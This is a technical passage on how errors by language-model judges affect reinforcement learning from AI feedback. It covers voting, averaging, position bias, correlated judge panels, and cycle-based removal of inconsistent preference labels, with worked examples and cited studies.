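A noisy update does lasting harm only if later updates fail to cancel it. If the judge makes new random errors when the policy trains on the same prompt again, it may underrate a response that it overrated the first time.

Systematic errors add up over training, while random errors partly cancel. Suppose that at each step the judge's bias moves the policy one unit towards longer responses, and random errors move it ten units in a random direction. The total movement from random errors typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 steps the bias has moved the policy 100 units and the random errors have moved it about 100 as well. After 10,000 steps, the bias has moved it 10,000 units and the random errors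 about 1,000. This example leaves out any further effect from the policy learning to exploit the bias.

Whether training uses stored data or runs online affects which label errors can cancel. With stored data, the judge labels each pair once and every later pass reuses that label, so random errors persist. In online training, the policy writes new responses at each step, so the same pair seldom comes up twice. Pair-specific errors therefore do less harm online than their persistence suggests, because they can average out across different pairs if they have no common direction.

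Averaging doesn't remove all the harm from random errors either. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) shows that, for updates based on win rates, independent label flips at rate $e$ multiply the expected update by $1-2e$ without reducing the variance of each label. At a flip rate of 25%, the signal is halved but the noise is unchanged, so a developer needs about four times as many comparisons for the same precision.

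*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar effect with rewards of 0 or 1. Judge errors multiply the learning signal by one minus the sum of two rates, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers and the rate at which it rejects right ones. If the two rates add up to less than 100%, the analysis predicts that the policy will still improve on the reference model. But it settles at a lower success rate than with clean rewards, because the penalty for drifting from the reference model stays the same while the reward for improving shrinks. Longer training cannot close that gap, though a smaller penalty or a noise-corrected reward might.

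Which labels are wrong may matter as well as how many. Yu reports in a draft that at a flip rate of 25%, independent flips made training collapse, whereas errors concentrated on near-ties barely affected it. A bias towards whichever response came first also had little effect, provided the order was random, because it then favours no particular kind of response. Gao and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between independent flips and errors concentrated on near-ties at equal noise rates. The two results don't directly conflict, because Yu used simulated control tasks and online training, while Gao and colleagues used small language models and stored labels.

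A group's mix of close and clear comparisons could also explain some of the difference. Errors on near-ties do little harm when the group also contains clear comparisons that the judge gets right. In Yu's landing task, policies trained on a language model's judgments landed far less often than those trained on perfect comparisons. Yu attributes this to the early attempts, most of which were failures of similar quality that the judge compared with little better than chance accuracy.

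### Do more accurate judges train better policies?

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that a more accurate judge often, but not always, produced a better policy. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Each policy wrote eight responses to each question, and one of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, checked them against written criteria. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on four test sets. Two policies, two judges and four test sets gave 16 comparisons for each change to the judging method.

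GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate when it gave ratings from 0 to 10 than when it gave true-or-false verdicts, but policies trained on its ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain was on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, where Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.589 with ratings and 0.557 with verdicts. Only three of the seven gains with GPT-OSS-20B exceeded the combined standard deviations of the two sets of runs. Across both judges, policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons.

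The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret because accuracy was measured differently for verdicts and ratings. For true-or-false verdicts, it was the share that matched a majority vote of three stronger models. For ratings, it was how close each rating came to those models' average, so a rating one point off counted as 90% correct. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge understood the responses less well.

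Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings helped because they left fewer ties. With true-or-false verdicts, 26% to 38% of response pairs in a group received identical rewards. In up to 8% of groups, all eight rewards were the same, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. Ratings reduced tied pairs in all eight settings. A slightly less accurate judge can therefore be more useful if it distinguishes between responses that a coarser judge scores the same.

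Ties can't be the whole explanation, because in one of the study's results they became much more common while the policy's scores hardly changed. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing a critique, tied pairs rose from 35% to 69%, and groups with eight equal rewards rose from 6% to 39%. The policy's scores went from 0.261 to 0.262 on one medical test and from 0.321 to 0.323 on the other. The tie figures come from the first 80 steps of a single run, so they may not be typical. But a tie between nearly equal responses may do little harm, since it keeps GRPO from turning a meaningless difference into a full-size update.

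Accuracy and policy quality agreed better for the other two design choices. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best accuracy in five of eight settings and the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Checking all the criteria in one call instead of separately lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave a better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. With a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ratings still gave the better policy in three of four comparisons, but checking the criteria together did as well as checking them separately. The results for those tests include only each policy's best score, not how much it varied between runs.

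## How much error does repeated judging remove?

Repeated judging removes random errors but keeps any error that the judge makes on most calls. In tests, repeating the same call has raised accuracy by less than five percentage points, mostly within the first few calls. Swapping the order of the responses, rewording the instructions or using a different model may cancel errors that an identical call would repeat.

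### Majority voting

The simplest method calls the judge several times on the same pair and keeps the verdict that most calls return. The temperature has to be above zero so that the verdicts can differ, and an odd number of votes prevents a draw if the judge cannot declare ties. Suppose each call picks the better response with probability $p$, independently of the other calls. With $k$ votes, the majority is right with probability

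$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

where $j$ is the number of correct votes and $\binom{k}{j}$ counts the ways of choosing which calls are correct. Take $p = 0.7$ and three votes. All three are right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. Five votes raise this to 0.837 and nine to 0.901.

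If $p$ were the same for every pair, enough votes would remove nearly all the errors. But some pairs are harder than others, and a judge may be wrong more often than right on the hardest. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on four fifths of pairs and 30% of the time on the rest.

| Votes | Easier pairs ($p = 0.9$) | Harder pairs ($p = 0.3$) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.780 |
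| 3 | 0.972 | 0.216 | 0.821 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.819 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.800 |

Accuracy peaks at about five votes, then falls towards 0.80. Adding votes makes the result more likely to match the judge's most frequent answer, which is wrong for a fifth of these pairs. A single call gets some of those pairs right by chance, but accuracy on them falls with each added vote. After about five votes, accuracy on the easier pairs has almost no room to rise, so it no longer offsets this loss.

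Voting also doesn't help when two responses are equally good. If the judge picks each one half the time, the majority vote will too, regardless of the number of votes. GRPO can still turn the result into a full-size update.

### Averaging instead of voting

A majority vote treats a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous verdict. Averaging keeps the difference. If three of five judgments pick A, A gets 0.6 of a win and B gets 0.4. A win-rate reward can add up these fractions instead of whole wins.

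Averaging the votes also avoids the loss that majority voting causes on the harder pairs. Where the judge is right 30% of the time, the better response gets 0.3 of a win on average, however many votes are taken. Adding votes only makes its share vary less around 0.3. Majority voting would cut that average to 0.16 with five votes and 0.10 with nine.

Researchers can also average repeated scores from a judge. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues at the AI company DeepSeek trained a judge that writes its own criteria for each prompt, critiques the responses and scores each from 1 to 10. They sampled several judgments and added up each response's scores. Eight samples give totals from 8 to 80, so two responses that tie on a single call can end up with different rewards.

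A developer who can see the judge's token probabilities can average the judge's scores without extra calls. Suppose the judge gives response A a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 8, and gives response B a 90% chance of scoring 7 and a 10% chance of scoring 6. The most probable score is 7 for both, a tie, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.9, so A wins.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these two ways of reading a verdict, using four judges, all now old, and two benchmarks with known preferences. The average was more accurate than the most probable verdict in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain much of the difference. When GPT-4o scored responses individually, its most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the average picked the better response 72% of the time. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied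 on 35% of pairs, and its average picked the better response on 69% of those.

This works less well if the judge writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually determines the verdict before the judge states it, so the probabilities show little of the judge's original uncertainty. When GPT-4o ranked pairs, the average standard deviation of its verdict was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer would have to sample several complete chains of reasoning from such a judge to find out whether different reasoning would have led to a different verdict.

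### Judging both orders

Repeating a call with the responses in the same order cannot remove position bias, and majority voting can make the bias worse. Suppose A is the better response, and the judge picks it in 80% of calls when it comes first but only 40% when it comes second. A majority of five votes favours A 94% of the time when A comes first, but only 32% of the time when it comes second. Averaging one call in each order gives A an expected win rate of 60%, which favours the better response.

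Lee and colleagues measured position bias in three sizes of PaLM 2 by having each model judge pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. In these cases, the largest nearly always chose the first summary and the smallest nearly always chose the second. The researchers averaged both orders for every label, so their results don't show how much the averaging helped.

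How a developer combines the judgments from the two orders can matter a great deal when the judge is weak. One method picks a winner in each order and calls the pair a tie if the winners differ. Another averages the two probabilities, then picks a winner. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, the first method returns a tie. The second averages these to 65% and picks A, because the judge preferred A more strongly in the first order than it preferred B in the second.

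Wang and colleagues tested both methods with Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. Picking winners first was 56.7% accurate, with ties counting as half right, and averaging first was 73.1% accurate. In a similar comparison with GPT-4o on the same benchmark, accuracy differed by less than a percentage point, presumably because GPT-4o's verdicts conflicted less often.

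For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the repeated judgments and then declaring a winner raised the mean squared error of the labels from 0.240 to 0.265, because some nearly even pairs got a confident but wrong label. Using the averaged probability itself as the label lowered the error to 0.222.

Liu, Wang and colleagues shuffled the responses before every sample. A developer who already plans to make several calls can reduce position bias this way without adding more, though with only a few calls some orders may appear more often than others.

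### How many votes help?

The most recent direct test is in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark has 2,458 items, each with a long output from an AI agent, one written criterion, and a human label for whether the output meets it. Some outputs are research reports and others are records of coding work. To test voting, the researchers took a fifth of the benchmark and had six judges each assess every item nine times at a temperature of 1. The table shows how many points majority voting added to each judge's score on the coding items, compared with a single vote. The score gives equal weight to criteria that the output met and criteria that it failed.

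| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Average | +1.6 | +1.9 | +1.6 |

On the research reports, five votes added only about half a point on average. Peng and colleagues suggest starting with three to five votes and using more only after checking that they are worth the cost.

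These gains are small compared with the errors that remain. On the full benchmark, the same six judges averaged 21 points below a perfect score on coding and 9 points below on research reports. Five votes therefore removed very roughly a tenth of the error on coding and less on reports, which means the judges made most of their errors repeatedly.

GPT-OSS-120B shows the same pattern as the example with easier and harder pairs. On 19.8% of the coding criteria, it was wrong in most of its nine calls. A single vote was right on 10.5% of those criteria, a majority of five on 4.4%, and a majority of nine on none, which was inevitable because the researchers had selected these criteria using the same nine calls. The size of the fall is less certain, because a few verdicts could move the score by several points. The coding test had about 170 items, and if the sample resembles the full benchmark,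 the output failed the criterion in only about 30 of them.

### Voting compared with one deterministic call

The gain from voting also depends on which single call is the baseline. At a temperature of 0.5, DeepSeek's judge averaged 67.9% accuracy across several benchmarks with one sample, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. But a single call that always chose the most probable next token scored 69.9%, so eight samples gained 0.7 points over it and 32 gained 1.1.

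A judge built on the same base model without DeepSeek's special training was no more accurate with voting than with a single deterministic call. Its accuracy was 67.0% with one sample, 67.6% with eight, and 67.8% with the deterministic call. Sampling had introduced random errors, and voting only removed most of them.

Lee and colleagues had found a larger loss two years earlier. Their best prompt asked PaLM 2 Large to explain its reasoning before choosing, and with a single deterministic explanation per pair, its labels agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time. They then sampled 16 explanations per pair and averaged the resulting probabilities. Agreement fell to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and 72.8% at a temperature of 1. Using four explanations instead of 16 changed agreement by no more than 0.4 percentage points, so the loss can't have come from using too few samples. The researchers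 suggest that sampling produced worse explanations. In one example, at a temperature of 1, the model credited one summary with a detail that only the other contained.

Peng and colleagues measured their gains against a single vote sampled at a temperature of 1, so the gain over a single deterministic call might be smaller. A developer should measure that gain before paying for more votes.

DeepSeek trained a second model to predict whether each critique had led to the correct answer, then added up scores from only the half of the samples it rated highest. This raised accuracy to 72.0% with eight samples and 72.8% with 32. The second model had learned from examples with known answers, so its ratings added information that the judge's votes alone do not contain.

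### Rewording the instructions

Some verdicts depend on how the prompt words the task. If several wordings all set the same standard, polling the judge with each of them could cancel the resulting errors, which would persist if one wording were repeated.

Peng and colleagues tested two prompts separately, without combining their verdicts. The strict prompt told the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence, and the flexible one told it to accept equivalent wording. On the coding items, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Both changes are much larger than any gain from voting, so a small labelled test set may be more useful for choosing a particular judge's prompt than for choosing the number of votes.

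Taking a majority over a strict, a normal and a flexible prompt requires three times as many judgments as using the normal prompt alone, and may give the same results. Suppose the strict prompt rejects every output that the normal one rejects, and the flexible prompt accepts every output that the normal one accepts. Then at least one of them always matches the normal prompt's verdict, so that verdict is always the majority.

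### Polling different models

A panel of different models can correct errors that one model would repeat on every call, provided the models make different mistakes. If each judge's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, then the average of $k$ verdicts has an error variance of $\sigma^2\,(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$. The panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

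independent judges. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine. With perfect correlation they are worth one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges on a classification task. Putting that into the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. No way of counting the votes could have corrected those 51. About half of the wrong answers on them reflected a systematic error the judges shared, which was overusing the label "contradiction". That label was correct for only 16.5% of items overall.

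Correlations may be lower when judges compare responses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. Choosing judges from different model families, or varying the prompt style or training seed, did not eliminate the shared errors. A unanimous verdict from these judges is therefore much weaker evidence than one from ten independent judges.

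A developer can't necessarily fix this by choosing better models, because better models tend to make more similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

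That figure does not apply directly to pairwise judging, where there is only one wrong answer and the relevant measure is how often two judges are wrong together. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to a judge's work. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation comes from the human ratings, since an unusual one makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

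Peng and colleagues' results look more favourable to panels. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had an average error overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. The measured values correspond to a correlation of a little over 0.2, similar to that of the ten open-weight judges. Three such judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, which is a real gain for a panel of that size.

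A panel also needs members of similar quality. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the best judge alone.

### The cost in judge calls

A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs. Judging each pair once takes 28 calls, and taking five votes on each takes 140.

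| Method for eight responses | One vote | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response separately | 8 | 40 |
| Compare neighbours in a circle | 8 | 40 |
| Compare every pair in one order | 28 | 140 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 56 | 280 |

If each training step uses 128 prompts, five votes per pair in one order take 17,920 calls per step, compared with 3,584 for single votes. Five votes may take less than five times the compute of one, because all five calls can use the same input. A developer who runs the judge on their own hardware can process the prompt and responses once, then sample five verdicts. The saving is small if most of the compute goes to the reasoning that the judge writes before each verdict.

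Developers can also stop calling the judge once one response has three of the five possible votes, since the remaining calls cannot change the majority. If the judge is right 90% of the time on every pair, this takes 3.3 calls per pair on average. Judging the group of eight then takes about 93 calls instead of 140 and produces the same verdicts.

### More votes or more pairs?

None of these vote-count experiments compared a policy trained on repeated verdicts with one trained on single verdicts. Liu, Wang and colleagues left the use of their judge in online reinforcement learning to future work, and Wang and colleagues say they did not explore the effect on RLAIF.

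An older result is weak evidence that small gains in label accuracy can improve the trained policy. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies on labels from different prompts. The first prompt's labels agreed with human preferences 76.1% of the time and the second's 78.0%. Human evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries in 59% of comparisons. However, this was a single pair of policies, and the reward model trained on the better labels was less accurate than the other (74.2% compared with 77.9%), so the better labels may not be why the second policy won.

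Instead of collecting extra votes on each pair, a developer could use the same calls to label more pairs. By Im and Li's formula, a judge that is right 70% of the time needs about six times as many labels as an error-free judge. Five votes per pair would cut the flip rate from 30% to 16%, and the judge would then need only 2.2 times as many labels as an error-free one. But each label would take five calls, so matching one error-free label would take about 11 calls instead of six. If every error is random, as this estimate assumes, labelling new pairs makes better use of the judge.

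Voting is more useful relative to collecting new pairs when those pairs take a lot of compute to generate, for example when each response is a long run by a coding agent. It is also more useful for stored datasets than for online training, where some random errors cancel out without voting.

Online training can still benefit from repeated judging if it compares every pair in a group. In the leap-year example, the average chance that an answer's advantage has the wrong sign equals the flip rate. With a judge that is right 90% of the time on every pair, three votes per pair would cut that chance from 10% to 2.8%, but would take 18 judge calls instead of 6.

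## How can contradictions among comparisons expose wrong labels?

If a group of responses has a correct ranking, contradictions among the labels that compare them reveal errors. For example, if a judge picks A over B and B over D, it should also pick A over D. If it picks D over A, at least one of the three labels is wrong. Unlike repeated judging, this check can reveal an error that the judge makes every time it compares the same pair.

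Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR) estimates a ranking from all the labels and deletes those that contradict it. It works best in large groups of responses where the judge compares every pair, and it usually misses wrong labels between responses ranked next to each other.

### How labels check one another

The correct order of the four leap-year answers is A, B, C, D. The judge might get five of the six pairs right but pick D over A on every call.

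The other five labels expose the error. One cycle is A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. Another is A beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. "D beats A" is the only label in both cycles, so it is the only one whose deletion removes both.

Three responses would not be enough to identify the wrong label. With only A, B and D, the three labels form a single cycle, which shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one to delete, because all three are equally suspect. In a group of $G$ responses, each label belongs to $G-2$ sets of three, so it can be checked twice in a group of four, six times in a group of eight and 14 times in a group of 16.

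### The smallest set of labels to delete

A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves a graph with no cycles. The minimum feedback arc set is the smallest such set, and in the example it contains only the arrow from D to A. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses the size of the minimum set to measure how inconsistent a judge is. This size is more informative than the Cycle Incidence Rate (CIR), which only records whether a prompt has a cycle.

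Finding this set is equivalent to finding the Kemeny ranking, the order that disagrees with the fewest labels. Deleting every label that disagrees with a given order leaves no cycles, because the remaining labels all agree with that order. Conversely, if deleting some labels leaves no cycles, the remaining labels fit at least one order, so the deleted labels include every label that disagrees with that order. The smallest number of deletions therefore equals the smallest number of disagreements.

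There is a statistical reason to prefer the order with the fewest disagreements. Suppose each label is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. If an order disagrees with $k$ of $m$ labels, the probability of getting exactly those labels when that order is true is

$$p^{m-k}(1-p)^k$$

Each extra disagreement between an order and the labels divides the probability of the labels under that order by $p/(1-p)$, which is 9 when $p$ is 0.9. In the example, the order A, B, C, D requires one wrong label and the order B, C, D, A requires two, so the labels are nine times as likely under the first order.

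Finding the minimum set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but groups in training are small. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Voting with the Graph*, proposed an exhaustive search for groups of up to ten responses. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) finds the exact set with integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. Even for 16 responses, a program that builds the best order from smaller subsets needs only about a million steps, which is very little computing compared with 120 calls to a language model.

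### How TCR works

The later version of the method, TCR, uses a quick approximation instead, the Eades heuristic of 1993.

1. The judge compares every pair of responses, and its verdicts form the same graph as for CIR, in which a tie adds no arrow.
2. The heuristic builds an order by removing responses from the graph one at a time. A response that beats nobody still in the graph goes to the back of the order, and one that loses to nobody still in the graph goes to the front. If neither kind exists, the response with the most wins minus losses goes to the front, behind any already there.
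3. TCR deletes every arrow that points from a later response to an earlier one.
4. Each response's score is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.
5. GRPO turns the scores into group-relative advantages.

If the labels contain no cycle, the heuristic deletes nothing. Each score is then wins minus losses, which gives the same advantages as a win rate that counts a tie as half a win. TCR can therefore change the training signal only for prompts with a cycle. For Qwen3-32B on RewardBench 2, one prompt in 15 had a cycle. The share may be higher in training, because responses from a single policy are often more alike and harder to rank.

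TCR treats a deleted label as a tie. Deletion means the judge's verdict on A and D is too doubtful to use, not that A beats D. Liu and colleagues chose deletion over reversal because reversing a correct label would add a false preference.

### When tie-breaking decides the result

In the example, A and B each have two wins and one loss, while C and D each have one win and two losses. Win rates therefore tie the best answer with the second best, and the third with the worst. Every answer has both a win and a loss, so the heuristic has to use wins minus losses, and A and B are tied at +1.

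If it takes A first, the remaining labels all fit the order B, C, D, and TCR deletes only the wrong label. The scores become 2, 1, −1 and −2, which restores the correct ranking.

If TCR takes B first, the remaining answers form a cycle in which A beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so all three are tied. Taking C next gives the order B, C, D, A. TCR then deletes A's correct wins over B and C and keeps D's win over A. A is last in the order, and its score of −1 ties with D's for the lowest.

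| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates, no wrong labels | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Win rates, D beats A | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| TCR, taking A first | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| TCR, taking B then C | −0.82 | +1.63 | 0.00 | −0.82 |

The figures are group-relative advantages. With plain win rates, the error makes the policy lose some detail about which good answer is better. The bad tie-break trains the policy to avoid its best answer. If a program breaks these ties at random, half the time it takes A first, and one time in six it reaches the order B, C, D, A. A program that always takes the first response in its list could get either result, depending on how the responses are numbered.

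An exact search would avoid this problem, because the order B, C, D, A requires two deletions and A, B, C, D requires one. A diagram in the paper shows another procedure, which sorts the responses once by wins minus losses. In this example, it always deletes the wrong label but can also delete up to two correct ones, again depending on how it breaks ties.

### Why wrong labels join more cycles

Liu and colleagues argue that labels that appear in many cycles are more likely than others to be wrong. They assume that each label is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. They then consider how often a third response completes a cycle with two responses that are $d$ places apart in the true ranking of $n$ responses.

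Suppose the label on the pair is wrong, so that the worse response beats the better one. A third response that lies between them completes a cycle if both of its own labels are correct, because the better response beats it and it beats the worse one. This has probability $p^2$. A third response from outside the pair completes a cycle only if exactly one particular label of its two is wrong, which has probability $p(1-p)$. There are $d-1$ responses between the two and $n-1-d$ outside, so the expected number of three-way cycles is

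$$(d-1)p^2 + (n-1-d)\,p(1-p)$$

If the label on the pair is correct, a response between them completes a cycle only when both of its labels are wrong. The expected number is then

$$(d-1)(1-p)^2 + (n-1-d)\,p(1-p)$$

On average, a wrong label appears in $(d-1)(2p-1)$ more cycles than a correct one. This difference is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.5 and at least one response lies between the two being compared. The table gives the expected number of cycles for eight responses and a judge that is right 90% of the time.

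| Places apart in the true ranking | Wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 4.86 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues summarise the difference as a ratio of about $p/(1-p)$, or 9 for this judge. That ratio compares a wrong label on the best and worst responses (4.86 cycles) with a correct label on two neighbours (0.54 cycles). Averaged over all pairs, the ratio is 5.2. They also state that wrong labels join more cycles than correct ones at any distance above zero, but for neighbours, wrong and correct labels join the same number.

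TCR relies on its estimated order rather than on counting cycles. Liu and colleagues tested this heuristic in a simulation. They gave groups of 8 to 12 responses a random true ranking and generated labels that were correct 70% to 90% of the time, running 1,000 trials for each of 25 combinations of group size and accuracy. On average, 85.2% of the labels that the heuristic deleted were wrong, compared with 20.1% of all labels. The figure was 76.3% for groups of eight and 91.6% for groups of twelve. Elsewhere they put the rate at 50% to 70% "in practice" and cite the same simulation, without explaining the difference.

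The 85.2% figure covers only the deleted labels, so it doesn't measure what share of the wrong labels TCR found, which matters just as much for the reward. The simulation also generated errors independently and at the same rate on every pair. It therefore tests how well the heuristic works when the theory's assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for a real judge.

### Errors between neighbours

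A wrong label that reverses two neighbours in the ranking creates no cycle, so TCR deletes nothing. Neighbours make up $2/G$ of all pairs in a group of $G$ responses, which is half the pairs in a group of four and an eighth in a group of 16.

Such errors may be harmless if neighbours are nearly equal in quality, but neighbours often differ by more than that. Reversing B and C gives C, which contains a false claim, a positive advantage and gives B a negative one. The other labels provide no evidence of the error.

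In small groups, TCR can miss even errors that create cycles. Suppose a group of four has one wrong label, equally likely to be on any pair. Half the time the wrong label is between neighbours, and TCR deletes nothing. Reversing A and C, or B and D, creates a single three-way cycle. Any of its three labels could be the wrong one, so TCR finds the error a third of the time. Reversing A and D creates the two overlapping cycles of the example. An exact search always finds this error, and the heuristic finds it two thirds of the time if it breaks ties at random.

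Overall, the heuristic would delete the incorrect label 22% of the time, and an exact search would do so 28% of the time. Of the labels the heuristic deleted, 38% would be incorrect, far below the simulation's 85.2%. With an exact search, 56% would be incorrect. Liu and colleagues say the theory requires at least four responses and preferably eight, but they used four to seven when they tested how group size affects training.

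TCR can also create a preference where the labels contain none. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three win rates are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. TCR arbitrarily deletes one of the labels and scores the responses 1, 0 and −1, which produces a full-size update. *BlitzRank* (2026), a method for ranking documents, instead treats the items in a cycle as tied, but in the four-answer example that would tie every answer and discard five correct labels along with the wrong one.

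### When errors are uneven or related

Judges make more errors on close pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that comparisons between items close in rank account for most of a judge's inconsistency. It also cites recent work in which 85–90% of transitivity violations came from ties, which TCR's graph leaves out.

Uneven error rates weaken the case for deleting as few labels as possible. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30% of neighbouring pairs, 10% of pairs two places apart and 1% of pairs three places apart. If every order was equally likely beforehand, the six labels in the example make B, A, D, C the most likely order. Three labels are wrong under this order, all of them between neighbours. It is still about eight times as likely as A, B, C, D, which makes only one label wrong but requires a rare three-place error. "D beats A" is wrong under both orders, so TCR would still be right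 to flag it. But deleting only that label would leave two others that are probably wrong.

Related errors are more dangerous. Suppose the judge prefers longer answers, but the longer answers are worse, so it ranks the four answers D, C, B, A. The one exception is that it correctly picks A over D. The graph has the same shape as in the worked example, but the label that contradicts the others is now the only correct one, and an exact search would delete it. Contradictions reveal labels that disagree with the judge's overall ranking, and those are the wrong labels only if that ranking is mostly right.

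Liu and colleagues acknowledge that error rates vary with difficulty and that some cycles may reflect real conflicts between qualities such as accuracy and creativity. They argue that cycles still tend to mark unreliable judgments even when the assumptions fail, and they rely on their training results as evidence.

### Classical ranking methods

Statisticians have long had ways to combine inconsistent comparisons without deleting any. Liu and colleagues tested TCR against four of them.

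Elo, the chess rating system, starts every response at 1,500 points. After each comparison, the winner gains points from the loser, and gains more if its rating was lower. The program goes through the stored labels up to 100 times, stopping early if no rating moves by more than 0.01 points. It will almost never stop early, because a win moves both ratings by more than that unless the winner was already about 1,400 points ahead. The final ratings can therefore depend slightly on the order in which the program reads the labels.

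The Plackett-Luce model gives each response a strength. For pairs, it is the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of the strength as the score. Fitting it to every pair in a group gives equal strengths to responses with equal wins, so in the example it ties A with B and C with D, just as win rates do. The algorithm as printed also fails when a response has no wins, because that response's strength becomes zero and its reward, the logarithm of the strength, becomes minus infinity. This happens whenever the labels fit a complete ranking without ties, because the last response has lost every comparison.

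Rank Centrality scores each response by the share of time an imaginary walker spends there while moving between responses. If the walker moves from loser to winner, good responses should score highest. The printed algorithm moves from winner to loser, which would give bad responses higher scores, though this may be a misprint. Even in the right direction, the single wrong label gives D, the worst answer, the same score as A, the best (0.31 each, with 0.23 for B and 0.15 for C), because A's only loss is to D and the walker therefore always goes from A to D.

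HodgeRank looks for scores whose differences match the labels as closely as possible. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if response $i$ beats response $j$, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. HodgeRank chooses the scores $s_i$, with a total of zero, that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j}(s_i - s_j - Y_{ij})^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$(G-1)s_i - \sum_{j\neq i}s_j = \sum_{j\neq i}Y_{ij}$$

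Because the scores add up to zero, the other scores add up to $-s_i$, and the left side is $Gs_i$. The right side is wins minus losses. HodgeRank's score on a complete set of comparisons is therefore

$$s_i = \frac{\text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i}{G}$$

A win rate that counts ties as half equals $(\text{wins}_i + \text{ties}_i/2)/(G-1)$. Since wins, losses and ties add up to $G-1$, wins minus losses is twice the numerator minus a constant. GRPO's normalisation removes both the constant and the scale, so HodgeRank and win rates give identical advantages. If a policy trained with one outperforms one trained with the other, the cause must be chance or a difference in how the two methods treat ties.

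HodgeRank can still help find wrong labels because it measures how badly each label fits. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes the underlying theory, which splits a set of comparisons into a part that fits a ranking, a part made of three-way cycles and a part made of longer loops. The longer-loop part is always zero when every pair has a comparison. In the example, HodgeRank scores A and B at 0.25 and C and D at −0.25. The label "D beats A" misses the fitted difference by 1.5, while no other label misses by more than 1. The largest misfit identifies the wrong label without a tie-break, even though that label is still used to compute the scores.

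### Merging several judges before removing cycles

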